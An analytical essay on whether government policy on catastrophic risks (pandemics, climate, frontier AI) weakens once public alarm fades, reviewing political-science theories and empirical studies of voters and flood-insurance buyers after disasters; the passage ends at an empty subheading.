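# Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 and the fading of political attention to AI risk

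## The claim and what would test it

Governments keep laws, budgets and agencies for rare disasters that could kill very large numbers of people or do irreversible damage. Pandemics are an old example and climate change a newer one. Since 2023, several governments have added frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Specialists in all three fields complain that politicians act during an alarm and lose interest afterwards.

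People in public health had names for this pattern before COVID-19. The World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) used the phrase "panic and neglect" for spending that surges in an outbreak and falls afterward. A year earlier, Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca had described a "fear-apathy cycle", which Duck of Minerva's *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020) took up again in the first months of the pandemic. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of fifteen politicians, agency heads and experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, described the pattern bluntly in *A World at Risk* (September 2019). The board reviewed the advice earlier panels gave after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried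 out much of it poorly or not at all. The foreword said that governments "ramp up efforts when there is a serious threat" and quickly forget them when the threat subsides. It also warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people.

Applied to catastrophic risk in general, the claim is that policy strengthens with an alarm and weakens when the alarm passes, even though experts judge the risk to be no smaller than before. The last condition matters most, because a smaller budget might be sensible if experts had lowered their estimates.

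The claim is about preparedness, the standing capacity a government pays for in advance to prevent, detect and respond to a catastrophe. Spending on the response should fall when an outbreak ends, so a fall in total spending is weak evidence of neglect. A fall from the peak also isn't neglect if spending remains well above its level before people became alarmed.

### The three cases in outline

COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020. On 20 January 2021, his first day in office, President Biden signed an order on the COVID-19 response and global health security. That year the G20 also commissioned a panel on pandemic finance, whose work led to a dedicated Pandemic Fund. In May 2023 Biden signed an order on "moving beyond" vaccination requirements for federal workers. In *Financing Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, the host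 J. Stephen Morrison said that preparedness had already faded as a priority before 2025. That year brought radical cuts in money and staff, and the most dramatic cuts were American.

American climate policy has swung with the presidency. Donald Trump moved to leave the Paris climate agreement in his first term. Biden signed climate orders on 20 and 27 January 2021, and another in September 2022 to carry out the energy provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act. Trump revoked all three on 20 January 2025, and further repeals followed.

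The AI case is the shortest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. During 2023 the G7 drew up a code of conduct for AI developers, Biden signed an order on AI safety, and Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the summit as the first high-level international political process on advanced AI and its safety. Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Both countries renamed their institutes in 2025, after a summit in Paris that focused on economic opportunity. Some attention returned in 2026. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, credits the release of a new model, Fable 5, with opening "a brief window".

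### What set off each alarm

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or shock that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. COVID-19 was an enormous one. In AllSides' *I helped advise the US government on the next likely pandemic* (2024), a co-chair of an American committee on influenza vaccines cites an estimate of nearly 16 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, with life expectancy falling in 84% of countries.

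Climate damage accumulates over decades. Floods, fires and heatwaves serve as smaller focusing events, but no single disaster marks the start or end of the danger. The period "after the alarm" therefore has no natural start date for climate change, and a test has to date it from peaks in measured attention.

Concern about AI in 2023 followed a product launch and a series of expert warnings. Kraus (2025) traces the sequence in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58% of American adults had heard of it, and a prominent open letter was calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. By late May, OpenAI's chief executive had testified before Congress and warned of human extinction. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht attributes the early policy successes to advocates who reached politicians, above all the British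 prime minister Rishi Sunak, when they were first encountering the technology. This period was a policy window, a short time in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, and it opened without a catastrophe.

This difference limits what the AI case can prove. The evidence that pandemics kill millions remained after COVID-19 deaths fell, whereas attention to AI risk fell without the feared harm having occurred. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, from an investor's blog, treats the change of mood as a case of powerful "memes" colliding with reality. But an expert who expected the danger to come from later, more capable models would have had little reason to change their mind after two years without a disaster. The AI case therefore tests whether concern based on argument can last, not whether people forget a disaster they lived through. The closest AI equivalent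 to COVID-19 would be a warning shot, a harmful but limited event that reveals a larger danger and might prompt action against it. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, thought that an incident of some kind could revive political interest, and advised having proposals ready.

### Measuring salience, expert belief and policy

Salience is how prominent an issue is in the minds of the public and politicians at a given time. It differs from how worried people say they are when a pollster raises the subject. Researchers usually measure salience with an open question about the most important problem facing the country, but this measure has a flaw that bears directly on the claim.

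Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pointed out that the survey question mixes how much a person cares about an issue with how far conditions are from what the person wants. In the simplest version of his model, an issue scores *b* × |*S* − *Q*|, where *b* is the weight the person gives the issue, *S* is the position the person wants, and *Q* is actual policy or conditions. The person names the issue with the highest score. For example, a hypothetical voter might give the economy a weight of 0.4 and pandemics 0.2. During an outbreak, the gap is 10 on pandemics and 3 on the economy, so the voter names pandemics, which score 2.0 against 1.2. Two years later the gaps are 2 and 5, and the voter names the economy, which scores 2.0 against 0.4. The share of people naming pandemics will therefore tend to fall after an outbreak even if people care about pandemics as much as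 before.

It can also fall because of unrelated events. The political science site Good Authority notes that an economic crisis or a pandemic may distract voters from immigration even though nothing about immigration has changed. Rewording the question helps only a little. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared the standard question with one about the most important *issue* and found very similar answers. A new version of the question in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) did better, revealing more concern about global warming than the standard one. A low score on the standard question is thus weak evidence of indifference. To measure politicians' attention, researchers can count words. Kraus found that "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI.

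Expert belief means how likely and how severe specialists in a field judge a catastrophe to be. Surveys, forecasts and assessment reports record it. A fair test would ask comparable specialists the same question before and after the alarm. Strongly worded reports are a poor substitute because they may be written partly to persuade. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, for instance, describes itself as an advocacy body as well as a monitoring one.

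Policy is the easiest of the three to observe, provided one looks at inflation-adjusted funding, laws and orders in force, filled posts and binding duties rather than names and speeches, which mislead. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, it dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit, but Kraus concedes that one could call the change largely cosmetic. Salience and policy can also move in different directions for some time. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* observed that political momentum waned in the main hall of the Paris summit while technical research and the drafting of a European code of practice moved ahead.

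Policies also end for ordinary reasons. A speaker in a Niskanen Center discussion cites research finding that American government programmes have a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of their first ten years. Over five years, that amounts to roughly one programme in five. A separate theory of catastrophic-risk policy is needed only if such policies end or change at a higher rate.

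### Decay and reversal

A policy can weaken by decay or by reversal. Decay happens through neglect, such as when an authority lapses, a post stays empty or no one renews the money. Reversal is deliberate repeal, cancellation or withdrawal by the policy's opponents. AI policy has a clear example of each. In 2024, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference to curb AI's risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus reports that the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. Biden's order on AI ended because his successor revoked it.

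Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill drew a finer version of this distinction, which Gravey and Jordan describe in *Policy dismantling at EU level*. Bauer and Knill asked whether politicians decide to dismantle a policy and whether they want the public to notice. Decay is close to what they call "dismantling by default", where no one decides anything and protection falls behind as conditions change. Reversal is close to "active dismantling", which politicians carry out openly and want credit for. Two other types can mislead an observer. In "arena shifting", a government hands the policy to another level, so it seems to vanish from national records although regions may continue it. In "symbolic dismantling", politicians announce cuts but don't make them. Gravey and Jordan studied European environmental policy from 1992 to 2016 and found plenty of talk about dismantling but very little dismantling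 in law.

If political attention fades, policies should decay through neglect. Reversing a policy requires someone to draft the repeal and put political effort into it, so the issue is still highly salient to at least that group. Inattention can still contribute, because repeal is easier once most voters are looking elsewhere. A reversal therefore does not by itself refute the inattention explanation. Determining how much inattention and active opposition each contributed requires knowing the order of events.

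### Four explanations and their timing

| Explanation | When weakening begins | Where | Likely form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | After the event, gradually | Every country that shared the alarm | Decay |
| Organised opposition | When costs arrive or come into view, even mid-alarm | Wherever those who would pay have political access | Dilution or reversal |
| Change of government | Suddenly, when the new government takes office | One country, at least at first | Reversal |
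| Revised judgement | After new evidence about the risk or the remedy | Wherever officials accept that evidence | Cuts or changes, with reasons given |

In the panic-and-neglect story, attention fades after a crisis. That is different from policymakers remembering the crisis but feeling they have done enough, which is what Amanda Glassman of the Inter-American Development Bank described at the CSIS event. She said that public spending on health and borrowing for it had both fallen after the pandemic, and she thought policymakers felt they had already spent a great deal, mostly on vaccines.

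Organised opposition follows a different timetable from fading attention, and France is the best example in Kraus's account. France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, was warning that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France's reversal came at about the time of the Bletchley summit, when governments' alarm was near its height, so it is hard to explain by fading attention. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a similar point about OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in fifteen months went from calling regulation "essential" before Congress to lobbying against what the institute calls a minor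 safety provision. Panic may even create opposition, since Price-Smith and Porecca thought that the fearful phase of the cycle could produce draconian and undemocratic measures.

A change of government leaves the clearest evidence, because inauguration dates are public and repeals cluster just after them. Its effects abroad are harder to identify. The United States has great influence in AI diplomacy, and Kraus suggests that leaders who want calm relations with Washington may hesitate to press for rules it dislikes. A gradual retreat by other governments could then look like fading attention but result from the change of government in the United States.

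People who blame panic and neglect for fading attention tend to overlook the possibility that policymakers revised their judgement. UnHerd, a British magazine, reports an analysis by University of Leeds academics who argue that WHO, the World Bank and the G20 overestimate the historical burden of epidemics and make too little allowance for better detection, which makes outbreaks look more frequent. If they are right, health systems could put some of the money that preparedness lost to better use elsewhere. Policymakers can also change their minds about the remedy without changing their view of the risk. Kraus lists AI's growing commercial success among the causes of the turn away from safety, and a politician impressed by that success might accept the experts' view of the danger and still think restrictions too expensive.

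These causes can all operate at once. Whittlestone names changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. The last does not fit neatly in the table, because fear of falling behind a rival country makes safety rules look like a disadvantage even where no company lobbies against them.

The strong claim would be doubtful if policy weakened while alarm was still at its peak, if it weakened only where the government had changed, or if experts had lowered their own estimates of the risk. The strongest evidence for it would be a country where the same government stayed in office, no costly rule was in dispute, expert opinion held steady, and funding still ran out.

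### One election in three cases

Such a country is harder to find because the three cases are not independent. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. These included his order on COVID-19 and global health security, his main climate orders and his order on AI. The opening statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention pandemics or AI, so the order gives no specific reason for revoking the orders on either.

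All three policies weakened after that date, but these are not three separate confirmations because they followed the same election. Evidence from before January 2025 or from outside the United States is more useful. Foreign evidence still needs care, partly because of American influence and partly because other pressures could reduce preparedness regardless of what people remembered about COVID-19. Elizabeth Cameron, a health-security specialist at the CSIS event, noted that rich countries were giving foreign aid a lower priority and that conflicts were absorbing more money.

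Another problem is that people compare these three cases because policy weakened in them, so the cases cannot show how often policy survives after an alarm ends. Estimating that also requires looking at safety policies that lasted.

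## Theories of why attention and policy fade

Political scientists have tried since at least the early 1970s to explain why the public loses interest in unsolved problems. Some of their theories concern attention itself, some how a proposal becomes law while attention lasts, and some what happens to the law later. Several imply that policy often doesn't weaken when attention fades, whereas the claim that catastrophic-risk policy weakens once an alarm passes assumes that the two decline together.

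### How attention rises and falls

In the classic account, *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest in most important domestic problems goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". His example was Americans' new concern for the environment.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this point than when people later became interested. A dramatic series of events then brings on "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which people are frightened but confident that society can solve the problem quickly without changing much about itself. In the third stage, they gradually realise that a solution would take money and require some people to give up benefits. Most serious problems come from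 arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. Cars, for example, cause smog and congestion but also let people get around. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and others get bored. By then another problem has usually reached its own second stage and is drawing attention away. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

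In Downs's account, people lose interest because they learn what they would have to pay or give up for a solution, not because the danger has passed. Interest could therefore start to fall in the middle of an outbreak, once people see the bills and restrictions.

Downs was fairly optimistic about what remains after attention fades. He wrote that any new institutions and programmes the government created while interest was high "almost always persist". He also argued that problems that have been through the cycle almost always receive more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public has yet to discover. His example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the War on Poverty and still operating in 1972. It turned out to be a poor example, because Congress replaced the office with another agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981. However,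 Head Start, a preschool programme the office had founded, outlived both.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle, generally those with three characteristics: most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting, or no longer is. Climate change fits reasonably well. COVID-19 in 2020 does not, because it disrupted almost everyone's life, but the danger of the next pandemic fits better. No minority is suffering from catastrophic AI risk yet, but many people benefit from AI.

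Downs offered no statistics. Peters and Hogwood looked for his pattern in the structure of the American government (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). They counted the times the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 in all, and grouped them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, but some peaks were much sharper than others. Two-thirds of the environmental events fell in the 1970s, while natural resources had only 29% of its events in its busiest decade. In five areas that they singled out, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. They concluded that activity falls from its peak but does not return to its old low level.

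That supports Downs on the aftermath, but the 66% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the five areas is education, where total activity peaked in the 1970s, the last period in their data. They left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and had no more activity afterwards than before. They also counted replacing or abolishing an agency as activity, so a decade of high activity can reflect dismantling rather than commitment. Counts by decade also can't detect a rise and fall within three years, which is roughly how long the first round of alarm about AI lasted.

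Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs left it unclear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. If a law passes first, the early enthusiasm produces agencies and programmes that remain after the public loses interest, but if people realise the costs first, those agencies and programmes may never be created. They thought that crises follow a different course. The Second World War could not fade as an issue while it was still going on, and the same is true of a pandemic at its height.

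The main criticism of Downs's cycle is that it fits too easily, since almost any issue in the news was once less prominent and later lost ground to something else. Downs let the stages vary in length and, as Peters and Hogwood point out, was ambiguous about which problems the theory covers. Pundit's *Up and Down with COVID-19*, a New Zealand commentary, matched his stages to the pandemic, down to an epidemiologist who had spent years "preaching to empty halls". Petersen applied the model to international events and terrorism, though Downs wrote about domestic problems. Because the stages are easy to find in hindsight, a real test would fix the signs of each one beforehand, for instance by taking the first official cost estimate or the first organised objection as the start of the third. If interest fell before either sign appeared, that would count against Downs.

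His defenders can reply that his full theory does predict a lasting gain, so it would be wrong if attention to pandemics and spending on preparedness fell back to their levels before 2020 or lower. It therefore contradicts the strongest version of panic and neglect. Polling on the environment gives him some support. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*, which reviewed ten years of surveys, found that pollution and ecology had largely disappeared from the lists of "biggest" problems that people named, but that support for environmental protection was more than a passing reaction to media coverage.

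In 1988, Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a rival model in which an issue can lose attention for reasons unrelated to the issue itself. They treated public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas can each carry only so many problems, and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. A war or a bout of inflation could therefore push pandemics out of the news before anyone had thought about costs. When few other issues are competing for attention, an issue should fade only if its own drama has run out. Unless researchers measure drama separately from attention, they can explain away most counterexamples by saying that the drama had run out.

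### Why some dangers hold attention better

Competition for attention doesn't explain why some dangers attract much more of it than others. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asked why Americans supported costly action against terrorism but were relatively indifferent to climate change. He argued that people weigh costs and benefits by intuition, and that several habits of mind affect the result. Under the availability heuristic, people judge an event likely if an example comes easily to mind. Under probability neglect, they react to a vivid outcome and ignore the odds. Outrage adds to the demand for action, and myopia leads people to give little weight to distant benefits. After 11 September 2001, all of these pushed people towards action on terrorism and away from action on climate change. In a later newspaper column, *Why the apathy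 on climate change?*, Sunstein added that warming is gradual and provokes no anger or disgust, whereas people were easier to mobilise about the thinning of the ozone layer because they feared skin cancer.

Sunstein's argument implies that Americans will support significant steps on climate only if they come to see the cost as acceptable, or if new information, perhaps a striking incident, convinces them that they have much to gain fairly soon. Broad support for expensive measures without either change would show that he was wrong. By the same reasoning, alarm about AI in 2023 should have been shallow, because nobody could remember an AI catastrophe.

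COVID-19 is harder for Sunstein to explain. Almost every adult can remember it, so availability should have made people exaggerate the danger of another pandemic and demand protection, as they did with terrorism. Yet repeated attempts to get a large prevention programme through Congress failed. People have offered several conjectures about this apathy. One, based on Sunstein's point about outrage, is that COVID-19 had no villain comparable to Osama bin Laden. The remedies may also be too dull, since improving ventilation or monitoring infections between cows and farm workers is less exciting than hunting terrorists. Or people may want to forget the pandemic, much as many British supporters of EU membership would rather not reopen the argument about Brexit.

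These explanations are guesses, and at least two are open to objection. Many American politicians blamed the Chinese government for the pandemic, so it did have a possible villain. Dullness could help a policy survive, because a boring programme may also fail to interest its opponents. The wish to forget is the easiest explanation to test. If it is right, interest should have fallen most among the people whose lives the pandemic disrupted most, whereas the availability heuristic implies that it should have fallen least among them.

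### From attention to law

Attention affects policy only if someone can turn it into a law or a budget. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon studied how that happens through 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport in and around the American federal government. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, a disaster, a statistic or complaints about an existing programme lead officials to see a condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before any politician wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when the three streams come together, and advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to get their favourite proposals adopted.

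A lot of attention to an issue doesn't open a policy window by itself. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the example of American immigration reform, where the debate is so partisan that proposals are unlikely to win support from both parties.

Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close. Participants may feel that they have dealt with the problem by passing a measure. Amanda Glassman observed something similar among policymakers who had spent heavily on COVID-19 vaccines. Participants may also fail to get a decision and stop trying. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, the people in key positions may change, or nobody may have a workable proposal. Any of these can happen even if experts' view of the danger stays the same.

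Kingdon's theory is difficult to refute, because analysts usually infer that a policy window was open from the fact that a law passed. It does rule out a major new measure passing soon after a shock if nobody had worked on the idea before. It predicts much less about what happens after a measure passes. Presumably a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, and repeal needs its own window. An election can open one for a policy's opponents as easily as for its supporters.

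Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues over decades in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) summarises the main observation that policy in most areas changes little from year to year but occasionally changes a great deal. Policy stays stable because small communities of officials, legislators and interest groups run a policy area with little interference as long as the public has a favourable image of it. When that image changes and attention rises, outsiders take the issue to other committees, to the courts or to another level of government, and policy can change quickly. In the United States, for example, early enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power put its promoters in charge, but critics had broken their control by the 1970s.

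Baumgartner and Jones thought that Downs had described only one kind of surge in public attention. A wave of enthusiasm creates institutions that keep running their policy area after the public has moved on, whereas a wave of criticism attacks existing institutions. Rising attention can therefore destroy a policy, while a decline in attention can protect one.

The theory would be in doubt if policies usually shrank in steady, moderate steps after an alarm. The evidence for it is statistical. Annual changes in government budgets include more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more enormous ones than a bell curve with the same spread. But a pattern across thousands of budget lines doesn't show whether a particular pandemic fund will survive. Almost any single history also fits the theory, because it allows for both stability and upheaval without predicting when either will occur.

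Thomas Birkland asked why some disasters change policy and others don't. In *After Disaster* (1997), he narrowed the usual definition of focusing events to those that are fairly rare, concentrated on a particular place or group, and known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Such events give an advantage to groups that want change, but only if such groups exist. Earthquakes led to more serious discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, because seismologists and engineers formed an organised community with proposals to offer, and there was no real equivalent for hurricanes. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland studied whether disasters lead to learning, looking for evidence that people had debated what caused the event and that the new policy reflected the debate. A government has not necessarily learned anything if it passes a long-favoured proposal after a disaster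 regardless of what caused it.

Birkland's theory predicts that a disaster will bring relief money but little lasting prevention if no organised experts were working on the problem beforehand. Pandemics have had a large community of specialists for decades, so the theory also predicts real learning after 2020. If there was little, something else must have prevented it. One possible explanation, based on Birkland's definition of a focusing event, is that COVID-19 spread over months and harmed people everywhere, so no single place or group had a special reason to keep pressing for change.

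### Why useful prevention can look like waste

Politicians sometimes complain that they would get no credit for preventing a pandemic, because nobody would notice one that didn't happen. This is puzzling, since voters who would benefit from more prevention ought to support candidates who provide it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) offer an explanation based on a formal model with fully rational voters, so it doesn't rely on short memories or any of Sunstein's biases.

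The players are politicians and the voters who decide whether to re-elect them. Prevention costs money immediately, but its benefits come over time. Voters don't know politicians' motives and have to infer them from what politicians do. Spending on prevention is ambiguous evidence of those motives. A mayor may order a sea wall because the town needs one or because a friend owns the construction company, and there may be no flood before the election to show whether the wall works.

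A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that 80 of 100 politicians are public-spirited and 20 profit privately from contracts. Each could build a sea wall that is worth its cost. Twelve of the 20 profiteers build one because the private gain outweighs the risk to their careers. Only 8 of the 80 public-spirited politicians do, because the rest expect to lose votes. So 40% of the 20 builders are public-spirited, compared with 90% of the 80 politicians who hold back and 80% of potential challengers, who come from the same pool. Voters who want an honest politician for the next term should therefore remove the builders and keep the others, even though they know the wall was worth building. The public-spirited politicians were right to expect punishment, and the 80 politicians who spent too little are re-elected.

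Gailmard and Patty similarly conclude that voters who are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention re-elect them at very high rates, and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

The model explains constant underspending better than it explains fading. It doesn't depend on the time since the last disaster, so something else must cause spending to surge and then fall. One possible cause is an outbreak, during which the benefits of spending arrive before the election. Polls in which people say they favour prevention don't refute the model, because its voters want more prevention too. Evidence that voters reward politicians for spending on prevention would be a problem for the model, but researchers disagree about whether voters do this. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found no electoral reward for preparedness spending, while *The Politics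 of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support for candidates who pursue prevention.

### What keeps a policy in place

Most of this work follows a policy only until a law passes or a budget is set. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied what happens afterwards. He compared American reforms that lasted with ones that did not, looking at reforms meant to serve the general public at the expense of narrower interests. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes. Airlines reorganised their networks around the new rules, so going back would have been expensive for them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. It left no comparable group with a large stake in keeping the tax code simple, and Congress later added new breaks.

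Patashnik argues that passing a reform does little to ensure that it lasts. A reform is more likely to last if businesses and other organisations have made investments that pay off only while it continues, if it has changed which groups exist and whom they side with, and if its opponents have lost the offices through which they could undo it. Downs had similarly expected concern for the environment to fade more slowly than concern for most other issues, partly because pollution had identifiable villains and partly because an industry would develop to control it.

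Pandemic preparedness does badly by these standards. Its main beneficiaries will never know that they would otherwise have fallen ill, so they can't organise to defend it. Vaccine manufacturers with standing contracts and health department staff have a more direct stake. Clean-energy subsidies should create stronger defenders, because a company that builds a factory in reliance on a tax credit has good reason to fight for it. A new office for testing AI models has its staff and some outside researchers to defend it, but the companies whose models it tests are much better organised. Patashnik's theory therefore predicts that programmes created in response to the same alarm will fare differently, and that public attention will have little effect on which ones last.

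The danger again is circularity, since almost any programme that has survived benefits somebody. A fair test would measure a policy's investments and allies before anyone challenges it. It would count against Patashnik if a policy with heavy private investment behind it were quickly repealed, or if a policy in which nobody had a stake lasted a long time. Survival also depends on other factors, such as how broad the original support was and whether the programme seems to work. *The Policyscape and the Challenges of Contemporary Politics to Policy Maintenance* (2016) points out that policies also change through their own effects, many of them unintended, so an old law can need upkeep even when nobody attacks it. Defenders may also preserve a programme's budget without preserving its purpose. For example, a supplier with a stockpile contract wants it renewed whether or not the contents would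 be useful in the next outbreak.

### What the theories predict

Most of these authors did not treat budgets, agencies and statutes separately, so several entries in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Money after an alarm | Offices | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs | Falls from the peak but stays above the old level | Mostly survive | Mostly survive, without solving the problem |
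| Sunstein | Follows vivid and recent threats | Grow where people feel fear and outrage | Costly ones need a striking incident |
| Kingdon | Rises while a window is open | Appear where a proposal was ready | Pass in short periods and last until opponents get a window |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Changes little in most years, with rare jumps and deep cuts | Run quietly until critics mobilise | Stay stable for long periods, then change abruptly |
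| Birkland | Goes to relief, and to prevention where experts are organised | Improve if people debate the causes | Reflect the causes of the disaster only after such a debate |
| Gailmard and Patty | Stays too low, with or without a recent disaster | Lack funds for prevention | Rarely require large spending in advance |
| Patashnik | Continues where recipients have invested | Last if they have organised allies | Hold if businesses have adapted to them, and otherwise erode |

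## Studies of voters, households and governments after disasters

Floods and storms happen often enough for researchers to test parts of these theories statistically. In any one year they hit some places and miss others largely by chance, so researchers can compare the places that were hit with those that weren't. The most useful studies follow American voters, American households that buy flood insurance, and national governments. Other researchers used the sudden arrival of COVID-19 to test whether a new danger makes people worry less about an old one.

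### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra found no electoral reward for preparedness. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties, comparing the vote for the president's party in each county with federal spending there on relief and on preparedness over the previous three years. Relief is money paid after a disaster, for instance to farmers who have lost a crop. Preparedness includes flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, after allowing for whatever affected the whole country in a given year.

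Relief spending won votes for the president's party. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party's vote share rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

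Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevented, since voters might have been right to ignore it if it didn't work. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1%, or $6.7 million, avoided about $49 million of damage, which is about $7.37 per dollar spent. The estimate rises to about $15 per dollar when later cycles are included, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value a year.

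The $15 figure is an average over past projects. Governments presumably do the most urgent work first, so the next dollar would save less. The margin of error is also wide, with the standard error implying a saving of anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in the first cycle. Even the low end exceeds the cost, but it is a much weaker reason to spend more.

The "myopia" in the title differs from the usual kind, in which voters remember only the last few months. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, and voters did not reward preparedness projects that a president had both started and finished within one term. Who received the money seems to matter more than when it was spent. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, while relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris had no detectable effect on votes. Voters may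 simply reward payments to themselves, and almost all preparedness spending is for shared purposes, with only 0.4% going to individuals.

If so, politicians have little electoral reason to spend on preparedness, whether or not people remember the last disaster. This would explain constant underspending, which Gailmard and Patty's model also predicts, better than it would explain a surge followed by neglect. After disaster damage in a county, relief spending there rose, but preparedness spending did not rise detectably.

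Some evidence suggests that voters can be persuaded to support spending on preparedness. In the late 1990s the US federal emergency agency, FEMA, ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points better in counties with those communities than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so something else about them could explain the difference. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited Project Impact with limiting the damage. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study in *Political Behavior* that traced opposition to a lack of information or to misconceptions, rather than to a lack of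 experience with disasters. If that is right, a government could build support by explaining its plans, without another disaster.

Very large disasters may have different effects. Experts had warned for some time about the levees in California's Central Valley, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved a bond measure with $4.1 billion for flood control. It passed easily even in Los Angeles, which stood to gain little from it directly.

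In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra treat this as evidence that even Katrina made people care more about preparedness only for a while. Concern probably did fall, but the two figures are not comparable, because the first counts people's top two priorities and the second only their top one. Any repairs made in between would also have lowered the second figure, since, as Wlezien pointed out, answers to such questions partly depend on how bad the problem is at the time.

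### How long households act on a flood

Flood insurance purchases show what people believe about a danger more directly than votes do, at least in the United States, where ordinary home insurance excludes floods and households decide each year whether to buy separate cover. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise a home's premium because it has flooded. So if more people buy insurance after a flood, it is most likely because they now think another flood is more probable.

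Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance purchases in 10,841 American communities from 1990 to 2007. He studied floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. He assumed that, after accounting for a community's geography and trends in its state, whether a flood struck it in a given year was random. The number of policies per person rose 8% in the year of a flood, peaked a year later at 9% above the pre-flood level, and then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the pre-flood level.

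These percentages are increases from a low base, and most households don't buy insurance even just after a flood. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance. In a town where 30% of homes have it, a 9% rise would take the share to about 33%.

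The reaction depended little on how much people could learn from the flood. Purchases rose by the same amount whether or not the flood was costly. They also rose about a third as much in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Local stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Viewers far from the flood responded as strongly as those near it, and viewers did not respond more when the flooded county's flood history was similar to their own county's.

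#### A model of learning with forgetting

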